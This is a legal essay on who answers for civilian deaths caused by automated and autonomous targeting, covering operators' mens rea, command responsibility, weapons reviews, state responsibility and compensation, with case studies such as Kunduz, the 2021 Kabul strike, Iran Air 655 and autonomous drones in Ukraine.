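**More data within reach.** Suppose the video is ambiguous, the minibus is on an open road, and a second drone will arrive in ten minutes. An operator who strikes at once has probably breached the Article 57 duty to verify. But Bo and colleagues point out that no war-crimes provision punishes a failure to take precautions as such. A court may treat the failure as evidence of an intention to hit civilians, though one hasty strike is weak evidence. The operator was negligent if he or she never thought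 of waiting, but may have been reckless if he or she had a real doubt and chose not to resolve it.

Lawyers could disagree about whether footage that nobody has yet recorded counts as available information. It seems better to count any information that a feasible precaution would have produced, since attackers could otherwise avoid the duty to verify by acting early. But if a minibus seems to be carrying a bomb towards a crowded checkpoint, waiting ten minutes for more footage may not be feasible.

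National law can be stricter than either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others use disciplinary measures. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. But the law of war gives lawful combatants immunity from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with that law, so a prosecutor may first have to establish a breach.

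**Approval without looking.** The operator accepts the software's recommendation within seconds, although the video shows children getting into the minibus. The Rendulic rule is little help here because the operator made no judgement about the information on the screen. But if negligence means acting without thinking about the consequences, it describes routine approval fairly well. Awkwardly, this means that an operator who watches the video, has doubts and fires anyway is at greater risk of conviction than one who never looks.

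A prosecutor could reply that the operator knew the software made mistakes and deliberately avoided finding out. Many legal systems treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, and in an earlier case the ICTY extended liability to attackers for whom it was "impossible not to know" that they were targeting civilians. The Rome Statute makes this argument harder to sustain. Article 28 holds military commanders liable if they "should have known" of their subordinates' crimes, and civilian superiors if they "consciously disregarded" clear information. The drafters included neither phrase in Article 30, and Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused.

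Repetition strengthens the case against this operator. Suppose the operator approves 100 targets from a list in which each name has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one target is a civilian is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. It is therefore virtually certain that the series includes a civilian, though the risk in each strike is still 10%. Because the crime is directing an attack at particular people, a court would probably examine the strikes one by one. It could still infer from the pattern that the operator had accepted civilian deaths, which would matter under the Protocol.

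Lowering the mens rea standard might not change much. In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo argues that even *dolus eventualis* would often not cover people who work with autonomous systems, because these systems change the conditions in which people perceive risk. To be reckless, an operator must be aware of a danger and accept it, but an operator with strong automation bias may never become aware of it, so a more convincing interface weakens the case for recklessness.

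### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, according to Hathaway and Khan. The crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

According to the American military's investigation, published in April 2016, the crew had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. In flight the aircraft's electronic link failed, so the crew could not send video or receive electronic messages. The gunship then moved to a wider orbit because of a suspected missile threat, and from there the target's coordinates led its sensors to an empty field. The crew searched nearby for a building that matched the verbal description they had received, and settled on the hospital. When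 the aircraft moved closer again, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew continued to rely on the description. Just before firing, they gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match.

Investigators of the Kunduz hospital attack concluded that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call this a war crime, because nobody had meant to strike a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged none. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) describes the killings as reckless or negligent but not purposeful, and quotes John Sifton of Human Rights Watch, who called the absence of charges "inexplicable". Just Security noted that states could prosecute on the basis of recklessness,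 or that the American military could prosecute ordinary crimes under its own code.

The investigators' reasoning would fit the Rome Statute fairly well. Under a recklessness standard, they would also have had to ask what the crew thought when the coordinates and the description disagreed. If crew members realised that they might have the wrong building and accepted that risk, they were reckless about its status. If they were so fixed on the description that they no longer noticed the conflict, they were negligent. The published account points more towards fixation. The missing data explains much of the mistake, but the crew also had correct coordinates and did not use them.

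### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. The strike team expected another attack and thought the driver had visited an Islamic State site and loaded explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity, and the containers in his car held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children in his family, as Hathaway recounts in a lecture on mistakes in war. The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a "tragic mistake".

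Here the video was accurate and the team misread it. They had intelligence about a white Toyota, a common car in Kabul, and interpreted a day of ordinary errands based on that intelligence. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication had led to the strike. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of law. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone.

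If the team sincerely believed that Ahmadi was about to attack the airport, they did not commit the crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute. It is harder to decide whether that belief was reasonable. The team had eight hours to look for evidence against it, but people at the airport could have died if they had waited for certainty. Said later found a child in the video. Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the proportionality rule would have required the team to weigh the danger to the child. The image was on the screen, so a strict reading of the Rendulic rule would count it as information available to the team. But failing to notice it in the rush before a launch looks like negligence at most.

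The military punished people for Kunduz, although equipment had failed there, but nobody for Kabul, where the equipment had worked. It did so because investigators found breaches of orders and of the law only at Kunduz. In both cases the military was investigating itself, and no court reviewed the findings. The ICC could in principle have examined both attacks, because Afghanistan is a party to the Rome Statute, but its prosecutor announced in September 2021 that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State instead of American forces.

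### Too much blame or none

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) draws on Elish's work on aviation, where control shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

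A fatal car accident shows how an operator can be convicted when an automated system also fails. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture and found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, much like an operator who approves without looking, but had little influence over the system's design.

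Operators of weapons face less risk of conviction, because the law of war crimes generally does not punish negligence. They are more likely to lose a post or a career. In the World Central Kitchen case, the army dismissed a major who had never received the convoy's movement plan. Binskin also found failures by the brigade itself, so the dismissal did not simply shift blame, but someone else was responsible for the missing plan. If states lowered the criminal standard for operators alone, they would make this problem worse. Bo worries that courts may convict operators for taking known risks when other people controlled much of the system.

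Other writers fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for the deaths. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that destroys a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the law deters less if foreseeable but unintended harm goes unpunished. Hathaway and Khan describe how a gap can arise even without an autonomous weapon. The commander trusts the intelligence, the analyst feels pressure to give a low casualty estimate, and everyone can believe that somebody else made the mistake. Both fears can come true in the same case, if a junior officer loses a job, nobody stands trial and the army keeps using the faulty system.

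Defenders of the present law reply that an honest mistake is not a crime and that acquittal is the right result. Heller applies the same standard to soldiers and to people who use autonomous weapons. JINSA's *This is what happens when the basic rules of war are ignored*, whose author helped Médecins Sans Frontières review the Kunduz investigation, notes that even highly trained forces make such mistakes. Punishing people who did everything they reasonably could would be unfair. It would also deter little, because they had no reason to act differently.

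This reply is convincing for an operator who had no warning that the picture on the screen was false. It is less convincing for operators who ignored a serious doubt or never looked at the screen, because they could have acted differently. States may have good reasons to keep such people out of international courts, such as the difficulty of judging split-second decisions, but they cannot justify it by saying the operators are innocent. Bo therefore rejects the idea that gaps in accountability are inevitable merely because they already exist.

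The reply also weakens when the same mistake keeps happening. Azmat Khan asks on her website whether errors that recur in predictable ways, and that nobody studies, are "really 'mistakes'". For an individual operator, the answer depends on what he or she has learned about them. Heller himself says that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using an autonomous weapon that they knew had behaved unpredictably. The same should apply to software that mislabels objects on a screen. An operator who learns from the investigation of a March strike that the software confuses minibuses with military vehicles cannot claim in April to have had no warning, but could still do so if the army had never investigated the strike.

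## Liability of commanders, designers and states

If nobody told an operator that the software confuses minibuses with military vehicles, the operator has a good defence. The commander who chose where to use the software, the engineers who built and tested it, and the state that bought and deployed it may have a weaker defence.

### Command responsibility without a crime

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their control, and to make sure that their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not free superiors from "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew of it, or should have concluded from information they had that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

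Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC can convict a military commander for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective control. The commander is liable if he or she knew or "should have known" about the crimes, failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them, and thereby failed to control the forces properly, and if the crimes resulted from that failure of control. Ford notes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that customary law does not require this last causal link.

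"Should have known" covers negligence, so the ICC can convict a commander for ignorance that would acquit an operator. The ICTY's test was harder for prosecutors to meet. Its statute required that the superior "had reason to know", and in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, its appeal judges refused to read this as "should have known". Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, stress that the judges required information that actually put the superior on notice, not awareness of just any risk. In an earlier case, the judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. A test report showing that software mislabels one civilian vehicle in 50 is an equally specific warning, but of mistakes rather than crimes.

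That difference is the main obstacle. Command responsibility makes superiors liable in connection with somebody else's crime. On one view that Bo and colleagues describe, a human subordinate must have committed a chargeable offence with the required mens rea. An operator who honestly mistook a minibus for a military vehicle has committed no such offence. The case against the commander then fails, whatever the commander should have known.

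Some writers try to avoid this problem by treating the weapon as the subordinate. Ford points out that tribunals do not always require prosecutors to name the subordinates, as long as they prove that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the commander's control. But a unit consists of people, who can form an intention as a machine cannot. Treating the weapon as the subordinate would also not help the victims of a misled operator, because in that case a person approved the attack.

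The Protocol covers slightly more than the Rome Statute, because Article 86 refers to a subordinate's "breach" and not only to crimes. An operator who skips a feasible check has breached Article 57 even if no court could convict them. A commander who knows that crews routinely approve targets without looking, and lets them continue, can therefore face at least disciplinary action. If the operator made every feasible check and was still wrong, the commander had no breach to prevent.

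### Fielding a system known to be inadequate

A prosecutor can also charge the commander with his or her own crime, without involving the operator. In a hypothetical case, a program flags 90% of military vehicles in tests and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The commander reads the results and orders crews to strike every flagged vehicle on a certain road.

| | Road into a town | Desert track at night |
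|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles passing | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles passing | 1,000 | 20 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 20 | 0.4 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 31% | 96% |

The commander knows beforehand that the crews will hit about 20 civilian vehicles on the town road. An individual operator, who sees one flagged vehicle at a time, may not know this and may have heard only that the program correctly identifies 98% of civilian vehicles. The commander's single order covers all the strikes and is practically certain to kill civilians.

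This comes close to the virtual certainty that the ICC requires. The operators' innocence would not protect the commander, who could be guilty of committing the crime through them. The defence would argue that civilians were never the object of the attack because the commander wanted to hit only military vehicles. No court seems to have decided such a case. A prosecutor could instead charge a disproportionate attack. Bo and colleagues accept that people who use a weapon knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm can be criminally liable.

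The case against the commander is much weaker on the desert track, where the chance of flagging even one civilian vehicle is about 33%. A commander who accepts that risk without good reason may be reckless, which could be enough for liability under the Protocol but probably not at the ICC. Ford thinks gross negligence can be enough for a war crime, but that is hard to reconcile with the ICTY's reading of "wilfully" or with the text of the Rome Statute. The same distinctions apply to a commander who sends out a drone crew knowing that the video is too poor for them to tell adults from children. The commander's liability then depends largely on whether the crew is watching an empty road or a market.

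In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, discusses what a commander must do after an accident. Miller imagines a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault and hits a civilian building. The commander had good reason to trust the bomb, so this is probably not a violation. But the commander must then have the fault investigated. A commander who does not, and keeps using the bombs where they may malfunction, violates the duties of command and could be criminally liable. Crootof had objected that an autonomous weapon might do something nobody could foresee, leaving the commander blameless. Miller replies that this can happen only the first time.

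The reply works for a fault that recurs in a recognisable form. It works less well if, over several months, software mistakes a minibus, an ambulance and a hay cart for military vehicles. These may look like separate accidents until someone finds a common cause, and Miller concedes that it is currently difficult, if not impossible, to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. Miller also infers criminal liability rather quickly from a failure to investigate. Miller cites Article 28, which again requires subordinates to have committed crimes, and a stray bomb is not a crime. Failing to investigate would justify disciplining the commander, and it would help to prove what the commander knew at the time of any later incident.

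Commanders may also say they relied on what headquarters told them. Bo and colleagues think users of a weapon may assume that those who developed and tested it acted in good faith. If a commander received a report with a false error rate, whoever wrote or approved it is at fault.

### Weapons reviews, designers and companies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers therefore need tests of the weapon's accuracy and reliability, and of the effects users can expect. The duty falls on states, not manufacturers. According to Bo and colleagues, the duty is not part of customary law, so it binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires testing and review.

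States have hardly any agreed standards for these reviews. It is unclear, for example, which software updates call for a new review, and a system that keeps learning might need continuous review. Reviewers can also miss a danger if they examine only the missile. If the danger comes from a program that labels vehicles, they have to test the program together with the camera, the link and the screen. A state that does not regard the program as a means of warfare may not review it at all.

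Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate by nature, and think such questions must be answered case by case. The table above shows why, since a 2% error rate is fairly harmless on one road and disastrous on the other. The most useful result of a review is therefore a list of conditions, such as a ban on using the program near towns. If these conditions are in the weapon's manual, a commander who ignores them gives prosecutors evidence of knowledge or intent.

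Engineers are harder to convict than commanders. The most likely charge is aiding and abetting, which under the Rome Statute requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who delivers software knowing that it performs badly at night is probably trying to meet a deadline, not to help anyone kill civilians. The ICTY did not require such a purpose, but it did require the helper to know that he or she was assisting a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake and the commander is also innocent, there is no crime for the engineer to have assisted.

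Prosecutors would also have to trace the fault to a person. Several teams and subcontractors may have written the code and labelled the training images, and a commander may have changed the settings afterwards. Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and engineers do much of their work in peacetime. Ford cites the Australian scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no war-crimes judgment that convicted someone for acts committed before the conflict began. This timing argument gives less protection to an engineer who updates the software during the war.

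The International Criminal Court cannot try a weapons company, because its jurisdiction covers only natural persons. It could try a director, but prosecutors would have to prove what that director knew and intended. Testing staff may have found a fault while sales staff signed the contract, so that nobody at the company knew all the facts. Some states prosecute companies under national law, and victims can try to sue for damages.

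### Attribution to the state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, generally whether or not anyone had a guilty mind. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001 in articles that lawyers widely accept as customary law. Armed forces are organs of the state, so everything they do in that capacity is attributable to it, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. State responsibility for the Uruzgan strike would therefore not depend on whether the pilot, the air controller or the captain made the decisive mistake.

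Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule for armed conflict. A party to the conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and it must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The Commission's articles also require the state to stop the violation and make full reparation.

The state acts through the people who deploy the software, so nobody has to attribute anything to the software itself. Malik and colleagues warn against relying on the rule for private armed groups, which requires the state to have controlled the specific operation. That test is much harder to meet and does not apply to a state's own military. Although engineers at a private contractor are usually not organs of the state, the officials who reviewed and bought their product are.

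Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility. She tests this on a hypothetical weapon that rewrites its own operating rules and that nobody can stop. A commander who fields such a weapon cannot foresee what it will attack and so breaches the duty to verify targets. The state is responsible because the commander's conduct counts as its own. Pacholska considers it unfair that, if the weapon had passed its review and the commander used it as tested, the state would be responsible only because the law treats the commander as a wrongdoer. She suggests that future law could treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, whose acts would count as the state's own.

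### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach

Attribution is thus fairly easy, and the main difficulty is proving a breach. Pacholska gives an example in which villagers carrying machetes for protection flee from an armed group at night and run towards a military base. An automated gun system flags them as a threat. The villagers ignore lights and warnings. The commander asks the sentries, who confirm that the group looks hostile, and then authorises fire. Suppose that no other check was feasible. The forces at the base deliberately targeted and killed civilians, but believed that they were attackers.

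Some lawyers consider an unintended attack on civilians a breach of Additional Protocol I. The Protocol's rule that civilians "shall not be the object of attack" does not mention intent. The word "wilfully" appears only in the definition of the grave breach, where it would be superfluous if the basic rule already required intent. Switzerland told the CCW expert group in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions.

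Others reply that making civilians the object of an attack implies some intention to attack them. The United States told the same group that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Pacholska finds modest support for this side in the official positions of the United States, Israel and New Zealand, in a 2017 British judgment on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and in a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims from the two countries' war. The old principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible also gives it some support. She considers it defensible to hold that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the principle of distinction. If so, the state is not responsible for the villagers' deaths.

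She rejects an argument that some scholars make for her own side, that these mistakes are lawful because states often compensate the victims *ex gratia* (as a favour, without accepting a legal duty). States also pay this way after obvious violations, so the payments don't show whether a mistake was lawful.

There is little case law. The 2005 award concerned damage from shelling, and the commission saw no evidence of intent "or other unlawful conduct", so it did not have to rule on mistaken identification. The same commission's 2004 award is more instructive. In that award, the commission held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions in air strikes that hit a neighbourhood, including a school, in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. It did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, and it thought the aircraft's computers might have contained inaccurate targeting data.

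A state can therefore be responsible for a data error that its forces could have prevented, whichever side is right about distinction. Of the four operators in the minibus example, three had probably or certainly breached the duty to verify the target, and their state would be responsible for those breaches. The dispute over distinction affects the outcome only for the fourth operator, who had no warning that the picture was false.

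Even then, the mistake may have been reasonable for the operator but not for the state. In the World Central Kitchen case, the army had the convoy's movement plan but did not pass it on to the brigade. The officers who failed to pass it on were organs of the state, just like those who ordered the strikes. It is unsettled how far a tribunal may combine what one officer knew with what another decided, and Bo and colleagues list linking several people's breaches as one of the practical difficulties. Combining the knowledge and the decision seems the better approach, because the state decides how information moves through its army and could otherwise reduce its responsibility by keeping officers from sharing it.

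A gap remains when nobody in the state could feasibly have corrected a false picture of the facts. Pacholska is right that this gap is older than AI, since an error by the sentries has the same legal effect as an error by the software. But AI may widen it in practice, because when a system has tested well, more of its remaining mistakes count as reasonable. She leaves open whether wrong intelligence from an AI surveillance system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, and warns against excusing every failure as technical.

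### Crootof's "war torts"

Crootof would make states pay for "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state is responsible even if no individual acted wilfully. Her 2016 article compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anybody having committed a crime. Courts responded by developing modern tort law, which makes those who cause certain harms pay for them.

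That version still requires a violation, so it would help the villagers' families only if a reasonable mistake counts as one. In 2022 Crootof proposed that states should pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well. The families would then have to prove that the base's fire killed their relatives, but not what the commander believed.

Such a rule would also give armies a financial reason to improve their data. Suppose the tariff is $250,000 for each death, and four people die in every civilian vehicle that crews hit by mistake. Using the program on the town road would cost about $20 million in compensation, and using it on the desert track would cost about $400,000. A second drone to check the flagged vehicles might cost less than the compensation it would save.

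The main objection is that states would have to accept the rule, and those that carry out the most air strikes would pay the most. A rich army might treat the tariff as the price of carelessness, unless criminal and disciplinary penalties still applied. An enemy might also place civilians near its forces to drive up the cost, although it already has military reasons to do so. None of these objections shows that the victims of an honest mistake should bear the loss.

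### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to shoot the airliner down seven minutes after the ship first detected it, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of his superiors.

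The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at them. One sailor had queried the aircraft's transponder, received a single reply with a code that Iranian F-14s used, and announced an F-14. His equipment was still pointed at the airport and may have picked up a military aircraft there. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

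In the last half-minute or so before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was losing height, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. It was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Three others on watch supported the petty officer, but it is unclear whether they reached this view independently. A medical team suggested that under stress he had rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers had less than a minute to decide. He was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude in real time.

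Kahn and colleagues say the ship's system identified the aircraft as civilian, but this seems to be an overstatement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system did have the correct altitude, but the error arose as people passed the information to one another.

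General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking the reports. Crist thought the last false report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had made a difference, found no culpable conduct on board and mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the censure withdrawn. The Navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaked findings blamed the crew. Yet Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the design had contributed.

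A war-crimes prosecutor would have had little basis for charging anyone. The petty officer apparently believed what he reported, and the adviser was careless at most. Neither had committed a crime for which Rogers could be held liable as their superior, and Rogers himself relied on what they told him. Whoever designed the displays did not intend to help anyone shoot down an airliner.

The attack was clearly attributable to the United States. If a reasonable mistake does not breach the principle of distinction, Iran's best argument under the law of war would have been the duty to take precautions, because one look at a console would have revealed the error. Crowe answered that a captain in battle cannot double-check every report. That is a good defence of Rogers, who was directing a gunfight, but a poor one of the adviser, whose job was to assess air threats and who had the correct altitude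 in front of him.

No court ruled on this. President Ronald Reagan offered *ex gratia* payments to the victims' families "for humanitarian reasons", according to a legal opinion by the US Department of Justice. Iran first complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), Iran was unhappy with the response and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. It initially relied on two aviation treaties, not on the law of war.

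The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the attack. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States promised $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The agreement mentions that the United States had expressed "deep regret", but it contains no admission of liability. Under its terms, it sets no legal precedent, and Iran gave up all further claims arising from the case. The court removed the case from its list on 22 February (*Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, 1996).

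### Victims without a court

The Iranian families received this money because their government had sued and the United States had agreed to settle. Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A government may trade its citizens' claims for something else, and the payment for Iran Air 655 was part of a $131.8 million package that also settled unrelated disputes. If the victims' government is the attacker or its ally, there may be nobody to bring a case for them. The ICC can order reparations only from people it has convicted. Claims commissions like the one for Eritrea and Ethiopia are very rare.

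State immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state's official acts, usually blocks claims that victims bring in their own country. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over the crimes of German forces in the Second World War. Since immunity applied even to claims over massacres, it would also apply to claims over a strike in which a drone crew misread a screen.

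The attacker's own courts are not much more accessible. Some of the Iran Air families sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*. American law preserves the government's immunity for wartime combat activities, and the court held that the same policy barred the claims against the companies. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court also rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two stolen fuel tankers after an informant assured him that no civilians were near them. The court held that German law on the liability of public officials does not cover such operations abroad.

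A family that does find a court must still prove that the attackers' mistake was careless, not reasonable. To do that, the family needs to know what was on the screen, what else the crew could have checked, and how the software had performed in tests. The attacker holds this information and may get it wrong in public. Crowe first said that the Iran Air airliner was diving outside its air corridor when it was shot down, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian territorial waters when it fired.

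Even parliaments often cannot get this information. Malik and colleagues examined bodies that oversee secret operations or defence in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They concluded that at most one of the six could lawfully receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude ongoing operations. Malik and colleagues also write that no state has disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Their study does not cover missiles and drones, but armies also closely guard the test results of those weapons. Without access to such results, a victim's family cannot tell whether a wrong label was an isolated error or one of many.

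## When the link is lost and the last human decision is the launch

If a picture reached an operator's screen, an investigator can at least ask what the operator saw. Many drones in Ukraine now fly where the enemy jams the data link, and some have no link at all. The last human decision then comes at launch, before anyone has seen the particular person or object the weapon will hit.

### Why jamming favours weapons that need no link

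Jamming drowns out a link's signal with radio noise, so the drone's video no longer reaches the pilot and the pilot's commands no longer reach the drone. An armed force can accept the loss of the drone, program it to turn back, or let it complete the attack by itself. Where jamming is common, many flights achieve nothing if drones are lost or turn back, so commanders have a strong reason to let them continue. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect.

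In the milder form of this automation, a pilot picks out a particular truck, and software locks on to its image and follows it for the last stretch, even if the link fails. The pilot has still made a decision about that truck. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported in September 2026 on Ukrainian defence ministry tests of modules that automatically guide drones onto moving ground targets. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

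In the more radical form, the drone takes off with a description of a type of target and an area to search, and no person chooses the specific target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that seems to work this way. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to recognise objects.

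A link can also fail mid-flight, and what the drone does next depends on a setting that somebody chose beforehand. If the drone is set to search for a target by itself, enemy jamming in effect removes the human from the targeting decision. Where jamming is routine, a commander can hardly call that unforeseen. Choosing the setting is therefore part of deciding on the attack, even if an engineer chose it months earlier.

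### The swarm near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", in which they searched for and attacked targets with no connection to a person. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

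The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and may gain from the publicity, but he also described something his government forbids, which makes the story somewhat more credible. He says his company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

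An earlier attack of this kind may have taken place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability had pursued retreating forces there, but its report did not make clear how much of the targeting the drones had done themselves.

The Bakhmut test may well have been lawful if the search area contained only enemy soldiers. But soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, are also protected from attack. The inspection flight could show the result, but not what the soldiers were doing when the drones found them.

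### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise its findings. A researcher at CSIS said these were the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

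Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones. It supports some conclusions much better than others.

| Question | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Could an operator steer the drone? | It had a camera but no antenna for an operator; none of the six or so drones in its group transmitted radio signals | Strong, if the Ukrainian account is accurate |
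| Could it recognise objects? | Experts reported an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer with images of the terrain, and code listing types of target | Strong, on the same condition |
| Did it choose its own final target? | Nobody observed the choice; experts infer it from the equipment | Probable |
| Was it aiming at propane tanks? | Experts infer this from the code and the place | Plausible |
| Why did it explode where it did? | It reportedly failed to get around a building | Plausible |

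Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia recognised its product in the pictures. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees the attack, though the physical findings are fairly specific.

By this account, the drone crashed on the way to its target, and the software did not mistake people for propane tanks. A piloted drone or an ordinary missile could also have crashed on the way. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away, but nobody can tell whether a pilot would have.

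People had already chosen the gas station. They apparently programmed the drone to fly there and left it to find the tanks. A gas station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any such use. If the planners had no evidence of it, the attack was unlawful at launch, regardless of what the minicomputer did later.

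### What the launcher has to verify

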